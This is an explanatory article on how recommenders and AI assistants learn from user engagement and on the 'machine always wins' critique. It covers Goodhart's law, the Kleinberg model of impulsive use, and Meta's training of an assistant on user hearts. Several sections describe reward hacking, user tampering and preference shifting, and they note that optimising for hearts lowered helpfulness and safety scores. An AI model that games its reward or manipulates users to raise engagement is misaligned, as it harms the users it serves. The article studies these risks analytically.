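# Reinforcement learning from user behaviour and the "machine always wins" problem

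## What is the "machine always wins" problem?

The "machine always wins" problem is the worry that when a company trains software on what its users do, the software gets better at keeping them using it, whether or not they benefit. The worry applies to video feeds, social networks, programs that schedule phone notifications and, more recently, AI assistants. All of these record behaviour such as clicks, minutes watched, replies, ratings and return visits, and their makers use the records to increase that behaviour.

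The phrase comes from the title of an extract that the *Guardian* ran in August 2019 from *The Twittering Machine*, a book by the Marxist writer Richard Seymour. The bookseller Schweitzer Online gives the extract's full title as "The machine always wins: what drives our addiction to social media".

### The gambling comparison

Seymour's argument starts with the experience of posting, in which the user writes a few words and waits for likes and shares as a gambler waits on the dice. The response is usually poor. Overdue's *The Twittering Machine* (2023), a reader's review of Seymour's book, quotes what Seymour thinks most gamblers hear: "you are a loser and you are going home with nothing". According to New Left Review's *Mind Forged Manacles*, he argues that gamblers expect to lose, and that on Twitter, too, people get hooked by the certainty of failure rather than the occasional win.

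Seymour (2020), in *Book of the Week*, an extract in the *Idler* magazine, calls the result an "addiction machine" and compares it with the Skinner box, the cage in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner controlled pigeons and rats with rewards and punishments. Phelan (2020), in *Richard Seymour’s The Twittering Machine*, stresses how often the book returns to users' own complicity: "there is something in us that is waiting to be addicted". Phelan also notes that Seymour wants readers to take the book as an essay, which is a reason not to treat its title as a finding.

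The comparison draws on fieldwork by Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist at New York University who spent fifteen years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas. According to Princeton University Press, which publishes her book *Addiction by Design*, the industry shapes its algorithms, machines and casino floors for maximum "time on device", and addicted players "play not to win but simply to keep playing". Some played for 24 or even 48 hours straight. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) lists four features that Schüll found first in slot machines and later in apps: solitude, bottomlessness (no natural place to stop), speed, and teasing (giving people almost what they want).

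Most of that list has little to do with learning. A feed that picked videos at random could still be solitary, endless and fast, but teasing requires something to choose the near miss. Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, describes software that works out what a person hopes to see, then withholds it and shows something close instead. The article cites no experiment to support his description. Meta and Google, which are appealing verdicts over harm to children, dispute that their products are addictive.

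The argument also holds that app makers no longer need to guess when a reward will bring somebody back, because machine learning software can learn the timing from data. Jaron Lanier, a technologist who became a critic of the industry, makes a broad version of this claim in Macmillan's *You Are Losing Your Free Will*, an extract from a 2018 book, where he writes of companies feeding people "dynamically optimized stimuli". This is plausible as a description of engineering. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decides, for each person and message, whether to send a push notification or drop it. For some types of notification it replaced an older system, and activity on the site rose. That rise doesn't show whether the timing exploited anybody, because it looks the same whether the notifications that bring people back are a nuisance or news from a friend.

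### How a video feed learns

That Facebook system uses reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their standard textbook, define it as learning what to do in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to try actions and see how much reward each one brings.

In a video feed, the *state* is whatever the system has on record when it chooses a video, such as what the viewer has watched lately and perhaps the time of day. The *action* is the next video. The *reward* is a number the system receives afterwards, such as the minutes she watches. Training is meant to increase the reward by changing the *policy*, which is the rule that picks a video given the state.

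*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version of this used in YouTube's recommender. The state, s, is a list of numbers summarising the watch history. Each of roughly a million videos has its own list, v_a, and the policy shows video a with a probability proportional to exp(s · v_a / T). The product s · v_a is the video's score for that history, and lowering T, the "temperature", makes the policy favour high scores more strongly. With only two videos, scoring 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would get 73% of the showings at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5.

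The scores come from trial and error. If a viewer watches four minutes of a cooking clip but swipes away a football clip after five seconds, training makes the policy more likely to show cooking in states like hers. Now and then the policy also has to show something untested, such as a chess lesson, to find out how it scores. These trials are run on real people. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues built a notification system at LinkedIn and avoided training it live because users could "suffer from an exploratory yet bad policy" (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, 2022). Instead, they trained it on a week of data collected from a small share of users.

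The learner is trained to maximize the total reward over time. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ for each step, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. For example, a documentary might earn eight minutes, after which the viewer leaves, while a recipe earns three minutes and leads to three more recipes of three minutes each. The documentary is worth more when γ is 0.5 (8 against about 5.6), but the recipe is worth more when γ is 0.9 (about 10.3 against 8). γ therefore sets the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count.

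Even a fixed recommendation rule that learns nothing can change what people do next. In an experiment on *WatchLens* (2026), a research platform for video recommendation, one group got suggestions from the same category as the video they were watching, and another got suggestions spread evenly over five categories. People with the mixed suggestions went back to the home feed more often, but the two groups left the platform at similar rates.

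### When the environment is a person

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever the learner acts on and gets its reward from. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a controller that adjusts an oil refinery, trading off yield, cost and quality. With a video feed, the environment includes the viewer. Yuan and colleagues write that their environment consists of "all users' interests and interactions", and their reward is a visit to the site.

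An objective is human-facing when the reward comes from a person's reactions in this way. Almost by definition, training favours whatever actions raise the reward. When the reward depends on a person's reactions, anything that influences the person can raise it, whether that is a better video or a trick. The same applies to the many products that use simpler methods, predicting a reaction and then showing whatever scores highest.

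*Engagement signals* are recorded user actions that a company treats as a measure of success. On the video feed in *RecoMind* (2025), they include save, watch, long watch (ten seconds or more), hide and exit. *RecoMind* bases the reward on the predicted chance of a save, which it treats as a sign of approval and interest. The save is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing actually wanted. People also save videos they never go back to, and the reward is the same for those saves.

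A *feedback loop* forms when a system's outputs shape what users do and the next version is trained on those actions. Facebook's notification model went through this loop repeatedly. In a live test, it at first matched the older system, then outperformed it as Gauci and colleagues retrained the model daily on data from the people it was already notifying.

Seymour uses "reward" for the like that a user receives in his Skinner box, while engineers use it for the number that software receives in reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training can run at once, with the user's clicks adjusting the policy while the policy's choices condition the user. Seymour's definition of the machine allows for this, because he means the writers, their writing "and the feedback loop they inhabit" rather than the cables and servers.

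### Three claims in one slogan

"The machine always wins" conflates three claims: that training leads a system to game the measurement, to exploit users' weaknesses, and to change users so that they yield more reward. Any of these could be true without the others. None requires the software to have a motive, since "game", "exploit" and "change" only describe the behaviour of a policy that training has favoured.

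Gaming the measurement, which engineers call *reward hacking*, means raising the recorded reward in a way the designers did not intend. Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose video apps have 400 million daily users, has had to design against it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy can learn the biases of a reward model (software that scores recommendations in place of real users) without actually improving. Raw watch time is biased too, in favour of long videos. Someone who gives up halfway through a ten-minute video adds five times as much watch time as someone who loves a one-minute video.

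Kuaishou's engineers adjusted the reward to account for video length and trained on real reactions. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. The new system, which also had a redesigned architecture, raised time in the main app by 0.467% and in a lighter version by 0.741%. But time in the app is itself an engagement signal, so these gains can't show whether the system was gaming its reward. Testing for that requires measuring the intended outcome separately, for instance by asking viewers whether their time was well spent, and checking whether the two measures diverge as training continues.

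The claim about weaknesses can be true even when the measurement is accurate. The gambler did sit there for two days, but that behaviour departs from the gambler's *reflective preference*, which is what a person says they want after thinking about it. Heavy use alone cannot establish this departure, because devoted fans also watch a lot. The evidence has to include users' own considered judgement and a comparison with a version that does not optimise for engagement, so that only the effect the policy adds is attributed to it.

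Confessions by insiders don't meet that standard. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, spoke of "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" in remarks that the Macmillan extract reprints. But he was talking about likes and comments, which people had designed on purpose, not anything a policy had learned.

The claim that systems change their users is the hardest to test. A *preference shift* occurs when a system's outputs change what somebody wants or believes. Suppose viewers who acquire a taste for livestreams watch twice as much as those who prefer short recipe videos. A policy with a long horizon can then increase total watch time by turning recipe viewers into livestream viewers, even if it loses some minutes during the change. Changing users because the changed users yield more reward is called *user tampering*.

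To show this, researchers would need to assign people to policies at random and measure their tastes or beliefs before and after. They would also need evidence that training favoured the change because it increased reward, since the change might otherwise be a by-product. The *WatchLens* experiment recorded a change in viewers' next steps within a session, but their behaviour may have changed without any change in their tastes.

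For all three claims, the kind of evidence limits the conclusion. A mathematical proof can show that manipulating users increases the reward under stated assumptions. A simulation can show that a training method leads a system to manipulate simulated users. Only data from live products can show that real people have been manipulated, and even then the reason may stay unclear.

### The word "always"

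People can say that the house always wins at a casino because it sets the odds so that the average bet loses, which makes its profit nearly certain over enough bets. A video feed is different because a good film can leave both the viewer and the company better off. Saying that the machine "always" wins is therefore a separate claim about how often, and under what conditions, the company gains at the user's expense. Testing that claim means counting cases, including those in which nothing bad happened.

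The critics disagree about the problem. Lanier (2021), in *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*, treats behaviour modification as a statistical effect that is more or less predictable across a population, though "for each individual it's impossible to say". New Left Review criticises Seymour for understating how much freedom users have, noting that Jeremy Corbyn and Bernie Sanders used these same platforms to carry socialist ideas to millions.

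LinkedIn's notification system fits the slogan less well. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same records, and only 38 earned more of the reward they were trained to maximise than the policy that had produced the records. The version they then tested on real users raised the number of sessions by 0.30% over a week while sending 3.49% fewer notifications, and people unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. The team had reasoned that frequent notifications bring people back today but drive them away later, so a reward that counts later visits should discourage sending too many.

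The test lasted only a week, and none of the reported metrics measures whether users wanted the extra visits. Still, the result rules out the crudest reading of the slogan, that more engagement for the company must mean more intrusion for the user.

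## How do deployed systems learn from their users?

LinkedIn's engineers trained their notification system with reinforcement learning, which is one of several ways a company can learn from its users. A company can rank items by predicted engagement, run a bandit that learns from immediate rewards, use full reinforcement learning, or keep whichever version of the product wins an A/B test. People tend to call all of these methods "the algorithm", and large products often combine several of them. The methods differ in which consequences they take into account, and so in what they can end up exploiting.

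### Ranking by predicted engagement

Recommenders typically learn to predict immediate reactions such as clicks, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. This is supervised learning, in which a model trains on past examples with known outcomes. A video site has billions of such examples because it records which videos it offered to each person, whether they clicked and how long they watched. The model predicts these outcomes for new pairs of people and videos, and the site ranks the videos by the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that someone will click on a cooking clip and six minutes of watching if they do, compared with a 20% chance and two minutes for a football clip. The expected watch time is 0.6 minutes for the cooking clip and 0.4 for the football clip, so the site ranks the cooking clip higher.

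Training of this kind rewards only accuracy. A model that correctly predicted that users would dislike every item would get a perfect score. The push towards engagement comes from how the system sorts items, and engineers choose what it sorts by. They can choose a signal that takes longer to appear than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model built around whether people return within a day or a week to images they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the model raised clicks on saved images by 0.95% to 1.42%.

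### Bandits

A bandit algorithm picks an option, gets an immediate reward and adjusts its later choices. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, but the roles are the reverse of Seymour's, with the software as the gambler and the users as the slot machines. A news site with three possible headlines might show each to a third of its readers, then shift traffic towards whichever draws the most clicks, while still trying the others occasionally in case the early numbers were a fluke. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reviews field tests by news sites of methods including supervised models, bandits and deep reinforcement learning.

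Matveev and colleagues describe a bandit as a one-step decision problem, in which the software's choices are assumed not to affect the situations it faces next. This assumption is often false for readers. A misleading headline may stop someone from ever returning to the site, but the bandit's reward doesn't include the lost visits, so clickbait scores as well as an honest headline with the same click rate.

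### Full reinforcement learning

Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, each multiplied by γ, the *discount factor*, for every step of delay. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that only the immediate reward matters when γ is 0.

Engineers usually also cut the sum off, for example at the end of a session. The horizon therefore depends on the cut-off, γ and the length of a step. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for a music feed in which each step is one song. A like ten songs from now counts for 35% of a like today, and a like in tomorrow's session counts for nothing because the sum ends with the session. If each step were a day and the sum continued across sessions, the same γ would give a like next week 48% of the weight of a like today.

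Facebook's Horizon platform checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. It first fits a model to the logged data. If nothing in the recorded state helps predict the next state, a supervised score is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. Notifications needed full reinforcement learning because much of the value of sending one arrives long after the decision to send it.

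### Keeping whichever version wins

A company can optimise a product for engagement even if the product's software doesn't learn. It A/B tests a change, keeps whichever version scores better on its chosen metric and repeats the process. The change might be a larger thumbnail, autoplay or a new ranking formula. Nobody has to understand why a change worked. Ten changes that each raise watch time by 0.5% together raise it by 5.1%.

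In reinforcement learning terms, a company running an A/B test is the learner, the version is the action, the metric is the reward and the length of the test is the horizon. A change that raises watch time for a week but drives people away in the second month will win a one-week test. A company could truthfully say that its feed uses no reinforcement learning and still be selecting strongly for watch time through these tests.

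This outer loop also applies to the other arrangements. Companies often use A/B tests to choose what a ranking model predicts, how much a comment counts relative to a like, and what value to give γ.

### YouTube's recommender, step by step

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, 2018) gives an unusually full account of reinforcement learning in a live feed. It describes part of YouTube as it was then. The policy was one of many programs that nominated videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model ranked the nominations. The reward depended on what the user did and was zero for any video they didn't click. Training added up the rewards over the following four to ten hours.

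The policy learned by REINFORCE, a *policy gradient* method. After each recommendation, training moves the policy's parameters a small step in the direction

R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of showing video a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that raises that probability fastest, and R is the total reward that followed. The more watching a recommendation leads to, the more the update raises its probability, and if it leads to none, the policy doesn't change. Suppose a cooking clip and a football clip have equal scores and the step size is 0.1. If the policy shows the cooking clip and the viewer watches for four minutes, the cooking clip's score rises by 0.2 and the football clip's falls by 0.2. The chance of showing the cooking clip then rises from 50% to about 60%.

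This works when the policy being trained made the logged choices itself. YouTube's policy learned mostly from logs of choices that earlier versions and other recommenders had made. Videos that those systems showed often have more entries in the logs, so training raises their probability more often, regardless of how much people liked them.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten items, where item 1 pays a reward of 1, item 2 pays 2, and so on up to 10. The old system favours the bad ones. It shows item i with probability (11 − i)/55, which comes to 18% for item 1 and less than 2% for item 10. Uncorrected training settles on a policy in which each item's probability is proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it:

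π(i) = i(11 − i)/220

Items 5 and 6 get the largest shares, 13.6% each. Item 10, the best, gets 4.5%, the same as item 1, the worst. The average reward is 5.5, which is higher than the old system's 4, but picking items at random would also average 5.5, and always picking item 10 would give 10.

The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an *importance weight*, π(a | s)/β(a | s). This is the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old system's. If the new policy starts by choosing evenly, each showing of item 10 counts 5.5 times and each showing of item 1 counts 0.55 times. That cancels the tenfold difference in how often the two appear in the log, and training now converges on item 10. Engineers call this *off-policy correction* because the policy being trained is not the one that produced the data.

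On a real site the weight is harder to calculate. YouTube's engineers had no usable record of β, partly because they didn't control all the older recommenders, so they trained a second output of the policy's neural network to estimate it. They also capped the weight at e³, or about 20, because it can be huge when β is tiny, and a single chance click could then change the policy drastically. Reweighting can't help with videos the old systems never showed, because the log has no data on them, so the team also introduced some randomness into its recommendations.

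Their other correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. If the policy makes K independent draws, the chance that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training to raise that chance, rather than π itself, multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With the team's choice of K = 16, the multiplier is nearly 16 for a video with a probability close to zero, about 3.3 at 10%, and 0.0005 at 50%. A video at 50% is already almost certain to appear, so raising its probability further would waste probability that could go to other videos. In a simulation with two good items and eight poor ones, training without this multiplier put almost all the probability on the best item, while the top-K version gave the second-best a substantial share. The derivation assumes that a viewer interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on its neighbours,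 neither of which is quite true.

The team tested these changes on live traffic, each against the version in use at the time:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on data that includes 5% of users with a partly random policy | +0.07% | not reported |
| Add the importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Add the top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Loosen the cap on the weight from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | not reported |

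The importance weight nearly tripled the proportion of nominations from outside the old system's top ranks, so training on uncorrected logs had been making popular videos more popular. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed to suggest that users were "getting more enjoyment". The top-K multiplier then lowered the number of videos viewed and raised watch time, which they also treated as an improvement, although neither number measures enjoyment.

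The experiments also don't show whether counting rewards hours ahead helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the team never tested different discount factors and that its simulations had no changing user state. The live tests do show that correcting for old logs and for multi-video pages changed the recommendations, and that the top-K version increased watch time.

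### How much reinforcement learning is in production?

YouTube's narrow use of the method is typical. The 2026 survey of documented deployments found that companies used reinforcement learning only in particular components of systems they already ran, as Facebook did with notifications. At Meta it tuned the settings of an existing rule for bidding on adverts, and at the ride-hailing company DiDi it supplies estimates to the program that matches drivers with passengers. Almost every case came from a handful of very large firms, and the gains in live tests ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent. Companies needn't publish what they run, so there may be more deployments than the survey covers.

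Reinforcement learning had shown larger gains in academic benchmarks. On a dataset of Amazon beauty products, Lin and colleagues report a hit ratio (roughly, how often a recommendation list contains the item the person chose) of 15.9% for the best reinforcement learning method and 9.3% for the best of three supervised ones. But those tests score a program against stored choices, so they cannot show how people would react to a new recommendation.

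In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest engineers Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning is hard to use in practice because it needs a great deal of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from a home feed to search or notifications. They instead added discounted rewards from later in the session to ordinary ranking models. This gives a supervised model a longer horizon, so a feed can optimise for more than the next click without reinforcement learning.

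Some newer recommenders generate the next item much as a language model generates the next word, and engineers train them with methods borrowed from language models. One such method, GRPO, samples a group of outputs and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests. The first version raised scores from the reward model, but its gains of 0.09% and 0.14% on two engagement measures were not statistically significant. The second version limited the updates to examples on which the reward model seemed reliable, and gained 0.43% and 0.35% on the same measures.

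Even a live system trained this way may not be maximising anything long-term. Matveev and colleagues argue that deployed systems such as OxygenREC and Kuaishou's OneRec learn to produce output that their ranking model scores highly, though OneRec's second version also trains on real reactions. Their own recommender optimises total reward over a whole listening session, where a like is worth 1 and a complete listen 0.1. YouTube's importance weight corrected only for the current choice, but the total reward also depends on later choices, so Matveev and colleagues multiply the probability ratios for up to ten consecutive songs.

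They trained it on a public dataset of five billion interactions with music. By their preferred estimate, it would score 0.631 per session, compared with 0.618 for a supervised model trained on songs that people liked or finished and 0.605 for one trained to predict the next song. That is 2% higher than the better alternative, but the estimate comes from old data, and they haven't yet tried the system on live listeners.

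Selection by A/B test is far more common in these accounts. YouTube, Pinterest and Kuaishou use different kinds of learning, but all three ran live tests and reported the results in engagement metrics. If a feed is exploiting its users, someone who searches its code for reinforcement learning could therefore easily miss the cause.

### Training an assistant on reactions

An AI assistant learns from its users through much the same loop as a video recommender, except that it chooses words instead of videos. The company collects conversations, turns users' reactions into a reward, updates the model, tests the new version on some of its users and releases it. The company then uses conversations with that version as data for the next.

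Meta trains its AI assistant using the hearts that users leave on replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also considered other signals, including thumbs up and down, whether the person keeps talking, the tone of their next message and whether they return the next day. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may exist because people who already like the product give more hearts.

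Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so most replies come with no reaction to learn from. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. This model can score any reply, including ones no user has read. It was also biased against refusals, because people seldom give them hearts, even when the assistant is right to refuse.

To update the assistant, the team had it write four replies to a prompt, scored them and trained it towards the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a hearts weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3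 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline checks, and helpfulness fell further at the 0.3 weight.

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest also using the reward model to block releases that it predicts would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on safety and accuracy. Predicted user approval would then influence both the assistant's training and the decision to release it.

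Meta's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, show the outer loop more clearly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations, eight of them released to the public between July 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team filtered the logged conversations and had trained annotators compare replies, partly by how engaging they were. The team then built reward models from those comparisons, trained a new chatbot and ran a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight public versions beat the baseline on engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in depth.

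Little of the reward came directly from users. Most of it came from annotators' preferences, because the team found user signals too noisy. The team ended up using only two of these signals to select training examples, the predicted chance of a thumbs up and the predicted chance that the person would continue the conversation within ten minutes. But the stated goal was engagement, which the A/B tests measured. Users could therefore shape the chatbot a good deal through which versions did well in those tests, even though their reactions played only a small part in training each version.

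A simpler design leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the chatbot drafts several replies, a reward model scores each for engagement, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Other researchers want to use people's follow-up messages, which can indicate that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the model by comparing its original reply with how it would have replied if it had seen the follow-up. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains on real conversations, but it uses a fixed set and only proposes a model that updates continually from its own users. The makers of ChatGPT and of the coding assistant Cursor have also trained on feedback from live users.

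Users can train a model even when no company intends it. People post the outputs they like, and the next model trains on text from the web. GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3, according to Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They prove that training each version on the outputs users kept from earlier ones is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for keeping an output and 0 for discarding it. A reward of 0 cancels the update, and a reward of 1 gives the same update as ordinary supervised training.

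In experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, a program that checked solutions to planning puzzles stood in for the users. After five rounds, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start in each of the three types they tried. Human users might keep an answer because it is correct, funny or flattering. Their choices act as a reward, but nobody writes that reward down where an engineer could inspect it. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against a model's safety training. Their proof covers training on selected outputs but not A/B tests, in which a company chooses between whole models, although those tests also select for whatever users' behaviour favours.

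## Why can more engagement leave users worse off?

Engagement can rise when a product becomes more useful, but also when it becomes slower to use or harder to put down. In one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave people very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more adverts because the adverts compared well with the results. Microsoft would have kept the bug if it had chosen the version that scored best on those two measures.

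More engagement can leave users worse off even when their tastes stay the same. A system can also increase engagement by changing what its users want.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the name.

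The mildest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional* Goodhart, which comes from selecting on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best. For a video feed, suppose a video's score is its value to viewers plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and value accounts for three quarters of the score's variance. If a video scores 10 points above average, its expected value is only 7.5 points above average. The score overstates the video's value, but choosing high-scoring videos still helps viewers.

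That reassurance depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If a few videos collect enormous watch time for reasons unrelated to their value, perhaps because people leave them playing overnight, those videos fill the top of the ranking. Raising the score further is then useless or even harmful.

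In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case in which the biggest errors tend to occur on the least valuable items. As the required score rises, the expected value of the selected items falls towards its minimum. In one version of their model, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected value to about a quarter. The example is constructed, and they note that nobody has established how common such error distributions are in real applications.

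*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimising a measure pushes it beyond the range where it correlated with the goal. People who use an app for 40 minutes an evening might be happier with it than people who use it for ten. A policy trained to maximise minutes could push sessions to four hours, where there is little earlier data and more time may go with lower satisfaction.

*Causal* Goodhart means changing a measure without changing what made it informative. People tend to watch longer when they enjoy a video, but autoplay can add minutes without making any video more enjoyable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The Bing bug is another example, because it increased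 the number of queries but not the number of questions users had.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe *adversarial* cases, in which someone with other aims exploits the measure. For example, a video maker might pad a clip to collect more watch time.

### A user with inconsistent preferences

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why watching is a poor measure of value in the first place. People sometimes keep watching things that aren't worth their time, even though they can stop whenever they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a familiar example. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl.

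Their model splits the user into two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, "system 1", the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self, "system 2", decides whether to continue. The model defines value as value to the reflective self.

A simplified version uses only two numbers: the probability p that the user continues after each item, and the average net value of an item. A session lasts 1/(1 − p) items on average.

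| Feed | Chance of continuing | Net value per item | Expected session | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +1 | 2 items | +2 |
| Second | 0.9 | −0.2 | 10 items | −2 |

A system rewarded for session length picks the second feed, because its sessions are five times as long. The user would be better off with the first feed, or with no feed at all.

In the full model, users wouldn't keep opening an app that leaves them two points worse off per visit, because the reflective self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts how the visit will go. A user therefore ends up at −2 only if they misjudge the app or arrive without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues mention one example of the latter, in which a friend shares a video and the user comes across it somewhere else.

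### What the full model predicts

The full model has four quantities. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective self is still interested. The user could spend the time each item takes on something else worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is now p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

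A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, and the second until the impulsive self lets go. In the second phase the user gains nothing and loses W on every item. Adding the phases together gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both totals are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has these effects:

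| Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column. Each step towards 0.8 looks like an improvement, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. The company in their model wants to make users happy and treats long sessions as evidence that it has.

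Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping videos are often good ones. Suppose the value of an item rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user now does best when p is about 0.29, with sessions averaging 2.4 items and a net value of 4.17. Up to that point, the user benefits as engagement rises. But engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.85, where sessions average 7.7 items and the net value has fallen to zero.

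Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part (p = 0). A feed whose items are worth 3 each and satisfy the user after two gives her a net value of 4. A feed whose items are worth 1.5 each and satisfy her after five gives a net value of 2.5 but gets more than twice the engagement. Similarly, a long series of instructional videos gets more engagement than one short video that solves the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every conflict between engagement and value in their model involves either greater moreishness or longer-lasting interest in items of lower value.

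In the same theory, maximising engagement is nearly right when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best session would average two items and be worth about 4 loses at most about 0.56. A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether it meets these conditions, because a better feed and a more moreish one both lengthen sessions.

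Asking users how satisfied they are can help. In the model, among people using one feed, longer sessions beyond some length are more valuable if q is greater than p and less valuable if p is greater than q. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

The number of options on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking the impulsive self, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. More options also give the reflective self better choices, so maximising engagement can lead to too many options or, in some cases, too few.

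The model assumes that the content doesn't adapt during a session and that the user doesn't form habits. It explains why long sessions can have low value, but doesn't estimate p for any real product. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume behavioural data mostly reflects fast, emotional reactions. If so, p matters a good deal. Measurements are needed to find out how often people use these products more than they want to.

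### Does behaviour reveal preference?

The main defence of engagement is that people show what they want by what they do, which economists call *revealed preference*. If someone says they like documentaries but then watches football for two hours, the viewing is arguably better evidence of what they want. On this view, calling the football a lapse replaces the viewer's idea of a good evening with an outsider's.

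Kleinberg and colleagues don't refute this. They take the reflective self's preferences to be the real ones, so someone who thinks the impulsive self has an equal claim can reject the conclusion that long sessions are harmful. In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make the narrower complaint that recommenders predict clicks while their makers hope to identify preferences. Relying on click prediction would be a mistake even if behaviour contained all the necessary information, because someone would still have to infer the preferences from the behaviour.

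The defence can fail even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose whatever they like best from two recommendations and the option of leaving. Most of these users mildly like popular items, while a small minority love niche ones. Engagement measures whether somebody chose a recommendation, but not how much they liked it.

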